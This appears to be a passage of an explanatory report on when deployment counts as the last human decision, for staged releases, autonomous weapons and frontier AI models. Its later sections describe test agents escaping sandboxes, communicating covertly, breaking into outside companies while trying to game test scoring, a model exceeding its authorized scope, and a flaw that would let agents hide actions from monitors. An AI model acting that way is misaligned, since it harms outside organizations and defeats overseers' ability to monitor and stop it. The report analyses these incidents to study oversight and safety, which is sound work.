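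Renewal is useful only if someone has time to examine the application. Suppose a regulator has issued 200 two-year permits and can properly review 50 a year. About 100 come up for renewal each year, so it has to renew half of them without proper review or let permits for safe systems expire. With four-year permits, it could review them all, but a system that became dangerous just after renewal could run for almost four years before its next review.

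Setting an expiry date also requires a safe fallback. If the benefits program's permission ends on a Friday and the office has no clerks to take over on Monday, the director will renew it regardless of the evidence. She should start the review early enough to hire clerks if she decides not to renew.

### Weaknesses of steps and limits

People who approve steps, like people who approve single actions, can start approving out of habit. After 20 releases without trouble, a manager may approve the next one without reading the results. A threshold fixed in advance prevents this for anything the company measures, but it may also discourage people from considering anything else, such as the testers' unease about OpenAI's sycophantic update. Approving a step remains a real decision only if someone can refuse it for reasons the threshold doesn't cover.

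Critics may also object that limits protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen. Limiting effects partly avoids this problem. A $2 million limit on an account, for example, stops any fault that would take the account past that amount, even one that nobody foresaw. But people still need to foresee which effects matter. If a bank limits only how much its loan program can lend in a day, the program can still unfairly refuse one group of applicants while staying within the limit.

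Commercial pressure is harder to deal with, because every step adds customers, revenue and people who depend on the system. If a company earns $10 a day from each customer, withdrawing the system costs it $10,000 a day with 1,000 customers and $1 million a day with 100,000. Managers will probably demand more evidence of danger before withdrawing it in the second case.

Google Cloud describes one way to resist this pressure. When people at Google find or reasonably suspect an error in a new release, they roll it back first and investigate afterwards, and nobody is supposed to take a rollback request as an attack. A hurried repair often fails or makes things worse. This policy works because it is easy to return to the previous version of the software. A robotaxi company whose customers have sold their cars cannot withdraw its service as easily. California reduces the pressure in the early steps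 by forbidding manufacturers to charge the public for rides during testing, but that protection ends with deployment, when the pressure is greatest.

Some harms, such as a single misuse that kills thousands, can be as severe in a small release as in a large one. Choosing users carefully helps more against these harms than limiting their number. Some AI developers do this by restricting a powerful new model to selected organizations, though the approach depends on those organizations keeping the model secure.

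Other harms appear only at large scale. A fleet of 20 robotaxis would not have blocked San Francisco in the power cut, so a trial with 20 would not have revealed the danger. *Canary Release* recommends adding users slowly to find out how much load a new version can bear. That works for ordinary load, but a company could expand for years without a citywide power cut, so it would still need to simulate one.

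## When is launching an autonomous weapon the last human decision?

The Harpy is an Israeli unmanned aircraft that searches an area its operators have chosen and attacks enemy radar installations that match its programmed criteria. The operators can't call it back once they launch it. They know that it may attack a radar in that area during a certain period, but not which one.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), which the Advisory Council on International Affairs wrote for the Dutch government with a committee of international lawyers, calls a weapon autonomous only if it selects and engages targets by itself, according to criteria that people have set, and nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. A person must also have decided to deploy the weapon knowing this. The definition therefore rules out operational control after the decision to deploy.

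The Dutch advisers compare this class of weapon with two others:

| Class | Who selects the individual target? | Can people stop the attack? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person | With some weapons | Tomahawk cruise missiles, the latest of which people can redirect in flight; fire-and-forget missiles, which they can't |
| Human on the loop | The weapon | If they are quick enough | Goalkeeper, which defends ships against missiles; Patriot surface-to-air missiles |
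| Human out of the loop | The weapon | No | Harpy |

For the advisers, a person is "in the loop" if they selected the target, even if they can do nothing after firing. Launching a fire-and-forget missile is therefore also the last human decision, but the operator knows what it is supposed to hit. The Harpy's operators can neither stop it nor know its exact target when they launch it. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws a similar contrast between autonomous weapons, which can be unpredictable, and a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

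### The narrow loop and the wider loop

The advisers call the selection and engagement of a particular target the *narrow loop*. The *wider loop* is the whole targeting process around it, which NATO divides into six steps. Suppose a NATO force with a weapon like the Harpy wants to fly transport aircraft along a defended coast. Its planners set that objective, identify the coastal radars as targets, and compare the weapons that could destroy them. The commander then chooses the Harpy, and the staff program its operating area and hours, launch it, and later assess the damage. During this process, they must also consider how the attack may affect civilians.

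If the commander sent a fighter pilot instead of a Harpy, the pilot could hold fire on seeing an ambulance beside the radar. With the Harpy, the commander makes the definitive decision to use force earlier, by deciding to deploy and activate it. People are no longer in the narrow loop, but the Advisory Council on International Affairs considers their role in the wider loop crucial.

The council argues that the weapon decides nothing, because it only follows human rules in response to sensor signals. That is a fair description of the Harpy, but it doesn't show that the rules suit the situations the weapon encounters after launch.

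### What a commander has to know

Because the decision comes earlier, the commander has to know in advance much of what a pilot could find out on the spot. According to the council, this includes:

- what the weapon can do in the situation where it will operate, and how it interacts with its surroundings
- how likely it is to misinterpret the signals from its sensors
- whether its programmed criteria leave room for attacks on false targets
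- under what conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain
- whether it can stay within international law and the relevant ethical principles in that environment

Most of these points depend on the place as well as the weapon. Suppose a weapon that hunts tanks mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. The chance that it makes at least one such mistake is about 0.5 percent if it passes five civilian vehicles in a desert, and about 86 percent if it passes 2,000 at the edge of a town. A commander who knows the error rate from tests but not how much traffic to expect can't tell which of these risks the mission carries.

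The council concludes that a commander should not deploy a weapon that doesn't suit the situation, and can be held accountable for doing so. But commanders can't determine on their own whether a weapon is suitable. They depend on engineers to make its actions foreseeable, on testers to try it in different scenarios, and on their own training. If any of these is missing, a commander may sign the order blindly, just as the director of our benefits office could sign her approval form.

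### Reasons to decide before launch

Speed is the most obvious reason to let a weapon select its own targets. Suppose a missile appears 18 kilometres from a ship, flying at 900 metres a second. It will arrive in 20 seconds. If an officer needs 15 seconds to recognize it and approve the shot, the gun has five seconds left to stop it. If four missiles arrive together, the approvals take a minute, but the missiles still hit the ship after 20 seconds. The council holds that a ship can't defend itself against incoming missiles without an autonomous system such as Goalkeeper.

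Weapons also have to operate where nobody can communicate with them, such as deep under water. A military that insists on supervision has to keep the weapon within range or program it to stop when it loses contact. If it is programmed to stop, an enemy could disable it by jamming the signal.

Before launch, people can limit the type of target, the time and the area. The council regards these limits as human decisions that strongly influence whether an attack is lawful and effective. In 2015, the systems closest to full autonomy worked in simple surroundings. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot, for example, guards the zone between North and South Korea, which is closed to civilians. It has a fully automatic mode, in which it doesn't fire at someone who raises their arms in surrender. It also has a frequently used mode in which people keep full control over the use of force.

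Finally, supporters of the wider loop argue that moving the decision doesn't remove anyone's responsibility. The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which negotiates in Geneva, shares this view. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) would keep states and individuals responsible for their decisions at all times, since nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

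### What can change after launch

The commander may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. This matters because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Whether an attack is disproportionate depends partly on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, and this can change after launch. For example, a radar may stand beside a road that is empty at dawn but full of refugees by noon.

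A target's legal status can also change after launch. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which can be a lawful target while an army uses it to carry soldiers but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These can also have civilians nearby, but they are much less likely to become civilian objects before the weapon strikes.

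People are harder to define as targets than tanks, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The sentry robot can recognize raised arms, but a wounded soldier may be unable to raise them. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, so it wants a complete ban on using them against people.

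Supporters of the wider loop can reply that tighter limits reduce the chance of such changes. Suppose civilians enter each square kilometre of a battlefield about once every 200 hours, at random. If the weapon searches an area of *A* square kilometres for *t* hours, the chance that civilians enter during the search is

*1 − e^(−A × t / 200)*

The chance that the situation will change is about 39 percent for ten square kilometres and ten hours, and about 0.5 percent for two square kilometres and half an hour. A commander who can't keep watching the area can therefore make a change unlikely by limiting the area and duration, if civilians move as regularly as this model assumes. They often won't, because an attack can itself make people flee into the area.

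The dispute is whether a commander can judge the legality of a whole set of possible attacks instead of a particular one. This seems plausible when the weapon operates for a few minutes over an empty stretch of sea, where nearly every possible attack would be lawful. It is much less plausible over a city, where the possible attacks differ too much for a single judgement to cover. An attack there can still be traced to the commander, but the weapon no longer tracks the reasons that matter, so it meets only one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two tests.

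The limits a military sets on its own weapon also don't control how that weapon reacts to others. The Advisory Council on International Affairs describes the danger of "flash wars", in which the programs of several autonomous weapons set each other off. It compares this to 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost almost 10 percent of its value within minutes. The market quickly recovered, but a battle can't be undone. A commander also probably can't test a weapon beforehand against the enemy's secret software. The council wants people to keep making the crucial decisions that could escalate a conflict. It also suggests a mechanism that automatically switches off a malfunctioning weapon, though this wouldn't stop two weapons that are both working as designed.

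### Does it help if a person approves each strike?

Putting a person back into the narrow loop may add little. The council acknowledges that the people supervising Patriot and Goalkeeper may be unable to intervene before the system attacks something it shouldn't, because each engagement is so short. They can still shut the system down after a wrong attack, or intervene if the software malfunctions or someone hacks it.

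Suppose an air-defence battery misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile and fires 8 seconds later, while its crew needs 15 seconds to notice the error and override it. The crew can't save that aircraft, but if they then switch the battery to manual, they can save another that arrives a minute later. They have operational control over the second error but not the first. To save the first aircraft, someone would have had to decide against turning on the automatic mode while friendly aircraft were nearby.

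Requiring approval before every strike doesn't solve the problem if approval takes only seconds. Suppose a program proposes 300 targets a day, of which one in 20 is wrong. An analyst who looks at each one for a few seconds may see a vehicle in the picture, but not who is inside. If the analyst catches one error in five this way, he or she approves 12 of the 15 wrong targets. A 20-minute check that catches four errors in five would leave only three wrong targets, but checking one day's targets would take 100 hours.

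An army that assigns one analyst to approve the strikes a program proposes can truthfully say that a person approved every strike. But most of the control lies with whoever decided, before the program was used, how many targets it may propose and how long the analyst has to review each one.

A person with good grounds for doubt can prevent a disaster. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American nuclear missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged the report to be a false alarm. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS* credits his instinct and professional reasoning, and argues that an automated system would have launched a counterattack. But Petrov was judging one reported attack rather than hundreds of proposed targets, and he was willing to disbelieve the computer. His case doesn't show that a person approving targets all day would usually do as well.

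### How the Dutch position changed

The Dutch advisers were more cautious in the Advisory Council on International Affairs' later report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022). They urged their government to seek an explicit ban on *fully autonomous* weapons, and called this the most important difference from their first report. They noted that states and other groups had greatly expanded their work on autonomous weapons since 2015, and that rivalry between the major powers had made an international agreement less likely.

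The advisers argue that fully autonomous weapons can't apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution by themselves, so using them is already unlawful. They want states to write this into a new protocol. Semi-autonomous weapons, over which people keep some control, can be lawful if that control is meaningful. The advisers want the Netherlands to invest in and regulate these weapons, partly because people react too slowly to stop threats such as hypersonic missiles.

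The Harpy's place in this scheme isn't entirely clear. The summary of the 2022 report describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage specific targets without human involvement. That could include the Harpy, since no person chooses which radar it attacks. Elsewhere the summary refers to weapons that learn their own rules, which the Harpy doesn't do. A ban based on the broader description would cover weapons whose use the 2015 report left to a well-informed commander, so a treaty would need a more exact definition.

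The advisers also say that for control to be meaningful, people who decide to use a weapon need at least a basic understanding of the information it processes and the context in which it will operate. The analyst with a few seconds per target would probably not meet this requirement. The advisers want people to exercise control at each stage, from design and procurement to use. They also suggest that states could accept strict responsibility for technical failures, under which a state would be responsible for the damage even if it had not been negligent. This would give states a stronger reason to test a weapon before deploying it, because having taken due care would no longer be a defense.

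### Legal review before acquisition

Government lawyers have to decide whether the armed forces may have a new weapon long before a commander can launch it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons and determine whether international law would forbid their use in some or all circumstances.

The lawyers might approve the tank-hunting weapon from earlier for deserts and forbid its use near towns, which would set operating limits for the commander. But they can't know whether refugees will be crossing the desert on the night of an attack. Legal review can therefore reject a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, but it can't replace the commander's judgement about a particular mission. Deployment requires two decisions, one about the type of weapon and one about each launch.

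A legal review can become outdated when engineers change the system. In its draft, the GGE on LAWS therefore asks states to review any modification that significantly affects target selection or the weapon's expected effects. It also asks them to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during use. This restriction would make it much easier to review a weapon that continues to learn, but it would also prevent the weapon from adapting when the enemy changes tactics.

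Procurement is the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and the weapon will interact, according to the organizers of a 2026 meeting on a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They add that states are changing their procurement procedures to adopt military AI faster, which may leave less time for both tasks.

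Outsiders usually can't check the quality of a review. The Advisory Council on International Affairs recommends that the Netherlands call on other states to put the duty to review into their national law, and notes that such laws could also require states to publish the results. An army is unlikely to want to publish the conditions under which its weapon makes mistakes, but it could publish how it conducts its reviews.

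The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012. In March 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the Trump administration announced that American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. A government can loosen its own guidelines, however strict, whenever it likes.

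### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't be aimed at particular targets. It has 128 member states and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023, the members asked a group of experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years and had to reach consensus, so a single objection could block the result.

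Delegates officially adopted the elements on Friday, 4 September 2026, but they had stopped the clock that evening and finished in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down" by demands from states such as Russia and the United States.

The definition no longer matches the Dutch one from 2015. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair explains that it depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose. A Patriot battery that can select and engage targets by itself therefore seems to be covered even if a crew is watching. The Dutch advisers had excluded such systems because people can stop them. Under the UN approach, people may have to provide the ability to stop a weapon as a safeguard, but that ability does not exclude the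 weapon from the definition.

The definition makes an exception for weapons that engage a "specific group of targets". Pakistan and others wanted to change this phrase to "group of specific targets", according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean peace campaigner who attended. They feared that an army could describe "people in uniform with weapons" as a specific group, let a machine choose among them, and claim that the machine wasn't autonomous. They didn't get the change, but shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record that the phrase means a group the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The definition still covers a weapon that chooses targets from a general category, so it should cover the Harpy.

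The December draft prohibits the use of a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. By July, the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep both provisions. The prohibition seems to have survived, because on the last evening Türkiye still referred to that paragraph as one worded as a "must". The references to those four qualities were removed. Commanders therefore still have to anticipate what a weapon will do, but the text no longer expressly requires weapons that make this possible.

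Under the December draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that destroys itself after two hours without finding a target would meet this measure even if nobody could stop it in the meantime. Its operators would have an operating limit but no operational control. Even a working stop command helps only if the operators notice a mistake in time to use it.

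In early September, Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the provision on deactivation (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The organization's later account of the cuts doesn't mention that provision, so it probably survived in some form.

Under the December draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations and train the people who use them. By the evening of 4 September, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must" instead. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, put on record that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. The December draft would also have required states to take its prohibitions and safeguards into account when designing and developing weapons, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removes the references to design and development. This weakens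 pre-deployment control where it is most useful, because a commander can't add a stop command or a reliable sensor just before an attack.

The experts also changed the central phrase. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the kind of control to vary with the circumstances. A ship's crew might let Goalkeeper fire by itself on the open sea but not in a crowded port. The final version has "control and human judgment". According to OhmyNews, Egypt objected that putting control first might let a state claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. China, Brazil, Pakistan, Ireland and Norway also wanted judgement first. The United States led the states that wanted control first, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea.

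Ireland and Norway obtained an additional sentence in the text. It requires people, however they exercise control, to use their own judgement to determine what measures the law requires, and then to carry out those measures. An automatic safety device therefore isn't enough unless people have considered whether it suits the attack. But the sentence doesn't require them to do so during the attack. Türkiye explicitly stated its understanding that the text doesn't require constant, direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

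The adopted elements therefore seem to allow launch to be the last human decision, provided that people can anticipate the effects, have set suitable limits, and have judged that the attack will be lawful. This is close to the Dutch advisers' wider loop of 2015, but the elements give less detail on how to ensure that the commander knows enough.

### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. Before the convention's November Review Conference, which is held every five years, three campaigning organizations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil and six other countries formally proposed starting negotiations.

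Russia wanted the experts to continue their discussions. At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said existing law was enough and each state should choose its own methods of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Austria replied, in effect, that more discussion would settle nothing, and warned that separate national approaches could undermine the law.

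The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The members gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

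When the two years end in 2028, the members must again decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block a binding protocol. Until then, humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, and each government decides for itself how much its commanders must know before they launch one.

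## Which decision counts as deployment for a frontier AI model?

The operators of a Harpy make their last decision about it when they launch it, but a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has no single launch. Its developer decides separately to start training the model, let it use tools, test it, use it inside the company, offer it to selected customers and release it to the public. Months can pass between these decisions, and the model can do harm after any of them.

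*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and counts training as development. If deployment instead means letting a system act where its actions have real effects, a model can be deployed before it has any users. The two definitions usually give the same result for models that staff or customers use, but can give different results for models in training or under test.

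### Six decisions by the developer

| Decision | Harm that becomes possible | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Someone steals the model | The company's leadership |
| Let the model use tools during training | The model acts on computers it should leave alone | Research staff, within company rules |
| Test its dangerous abilities | The model uses those abilities on outsiders | Research and security staff, within company rules |
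| Use it inside the company (*internal deployment*) | The model leaks secrets, damages the company's systems or spoils the training of its successors | The company's leadership |
| Offer it to selected customers | A customer misuses it or lets someone else get access | The company's leadership, then each customer |
| Release it to the public | Anyone can misuse it, and its mistakes reach millions of people | The company's leadership |

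In *pre-training*, the first and longest phase, a model learns to predict text and can't act on anything. The main danger is theft, and Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to prevent it, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Many tasks need tools, such as a command line or a browser, so the model's actions can affect other computers. Developers therefore run the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that should contain those effects.

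Once a model is deployed internally, the developer often removes much of that isolation on purpose. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Staff may also use the model to develop the next one, so a fault in one model could affect its successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

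Giving customers and the public access to a model allows misuse on a scale that employees could hardly match. Publishing the model's weights increases the risk further because nobody can reverse that decision.

The table simplifies who decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. But a team may start a test without asking any of them.

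### METR's warning about models before release

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that companies and governments were concentrating on the wrong decision. Most safety testing took place just before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that such tests can't catch a model that misbehaves earlier, during training or internal use. A model inside the company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. If the company develops the model in secret, the public bears the risk without knowing about it.

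METR compared frontier models to dangerous pathogens. A laboratory must contain a virus while scientists study it, even if they are far from making a vaccine.

A developer can't prove a model safe before testing it, and METR didn't ask developers to stop testing. A virus laboratory also experiments before it knows how dangerous a virus is, and it chooses its safety measures with that uncertainty in mind. These dangers were arguably hypothetical in early 2025, but the events of 2026 provide much better evidence of how dangerous a model can be before release than anyone had when METR wrote.

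### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, so that it could choose suitable safeguards. Agents running on two of the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with each other. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

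The technical report by OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test; those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
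| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
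| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely attackers and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

If the agents' return to the internet on 8 July counts as the first detectable sign, the time test from the factory's pump shows that nearly all of the delay in intervening was time to notice. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face about 77 hours after that sign. OpenAI's security system raised the third alert at about 276 hours, and staff began stopping the tests less than six hours later, at roughly 282 hours.

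Even then, OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack itself. The alert concerned later activity in OpenAI's own systems, and investigators linked that activity to the attack when they found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had discovered and stopped the intrusion on its own.

Counting from 8 July is generous to OpenAI. The company has since acknowledged, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Another team had seen the agents communicating in May, but the people who handled the 5 July alert did not understand that this was happening or what it meant. They therefore restarted the tests on 7 July without the evidence the other team already had, much as the benefits director signed her form without having studied the program.

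Operational control would probably have been possible. The agents took days to do serious harm, and nobody outside OpenAI depended on the test, so the company could stop it at almost any time. Stopping it fully meant switching off the agents and also removing accounts they had created. Hugging Face could reverse some of the harm by replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding machines. But the agents also downloaded private code and copied some private data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure who has seen it.

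OpenAI lost this control through an earlier decision. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but did not use it on these tests. It had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, which is sensible but makes containment and monitoring more important.

### Does the break-in confirm METR's argument?

The break-in confirms the central claim that a model can harm outsiders before its public release. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a rule that applied only at public release would never have covered it.

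The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. OpenAI's approval of the public version didn't cover what the model might do in a test without its usual safeguards. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A model can therefore be more dangerous in testing than in public use, so an approval needs to specify the conditions as well as the model.

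The evidence is weaker for METR's more alarming scenarios. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had received impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. They did not try to take over the company or recruit human supporters. This is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face suffered the same damage as it would have from agents with more ambitious goals.

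Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for the safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and independently confirmed the scale of the attack. The company chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their account. They had so many records to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's account of how it detected the attack, so the 276-hour figure is based on the company's own records.

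Developers other than OpenAI had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April, so a breach may have gone undiscovered for as long as three months. In August, Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by an outside firm. In September, and only after a newspaper inquired, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

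These cases make it unlikely that the July incident was a freak accident at one careless company, but they don't show how often tests go wrong. If Anthropic's three victims correspond to three of the 141,000 runs, the rate is about one run in 47,000. It could be higher, because many runs may have affected the same victim and the review may have missed other cases. Even a rate of one in 47,000 matters when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents in a single experiment, as OpenAI did in July.

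### Can developers now stop a test in time?

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the recorded July activity with the new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

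For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says it can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds. In July, these steps would have left more than a day to spare. Staff also no longer have to understand a fault before they stop the system, a weakness that Knight Capital shared.

The replay somewhat overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them by studying the same incident. A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

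Future agents may act faster than the July agents or learn to avoid the monitors. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI ultimately wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

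Monitoring also requires about 20 percent additional computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company under pressure could be tempted to leave it out of tests that seem harmless, much as OpenAI left it out in July.

### Decisions to hold back

Developers also held back at several stages in 2026:

| When | What the developer held back | Stage | Extent |
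|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| September | The strongest cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Public release | Access for a small group only |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's most capable models | Training, testing and internal use | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October |
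| November | Anthropic's next frontier model | Start of pre-training | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI restricted Astra because of what users could do with it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical", its highest risk category for cybersecurity. The company offered the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, so it released one model with different limits for different users.

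In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU adds that OpenAI researchers had voiced concerns. Staff unease was enough to stop this release, though it had not stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

During the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents found before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading the monitors. It set the conditions for restarting and the test of whether it had met them.

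Anthropic's delay affects the earliest of the six decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. News reports differ on what it postponed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Mathur describe a delay in training, while Scripps News also mentions a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that postpones only a release can keep training the model, testing it and using it internally, as OpenAI was doing with its research models in July.

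### Safety cases for a training run

In response to these incidents, OpenAI has begun to treat the earlier stages more like deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company is also introducing safety cases, which require staff to provide stronger evidence throughout training that the model behaves as intended. It accepts that this will slow its releases.

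Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For a training run, the safety case has to cover the training environment. Suppose a developer argues that an agent will escape from the sandbox in one run in 100, and that the monitors will miss one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, one run in 2,000 will end in an unnoticed escape, so an experiment with 20,000 runs would have ten on average.

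It is also doubtful that the safeguards are independent, because an agent clever enough to escape may be clever enough to deceive the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the agents that escape, the average rises to 100. A reviewer of such a safety case should therefore mainly ask how the developer knows that one safeguard will work after another has failed.

A safety case written before training begins is also weak because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can show that the sandbox is sound and that people can stop the run, but not how the finished model will behave. It can gather evidence of that only as training proceeds, which is a good reason to review the case at several points, not just at the start.

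### What commits a developer to hold back?

Most developers' commitments began as voluntary policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of these policies, found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Developers had therefore long accepted on paper that release is not the only decision that matters.

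Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026 with version 3, under which it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which outsiders can criticize but can't enforce.

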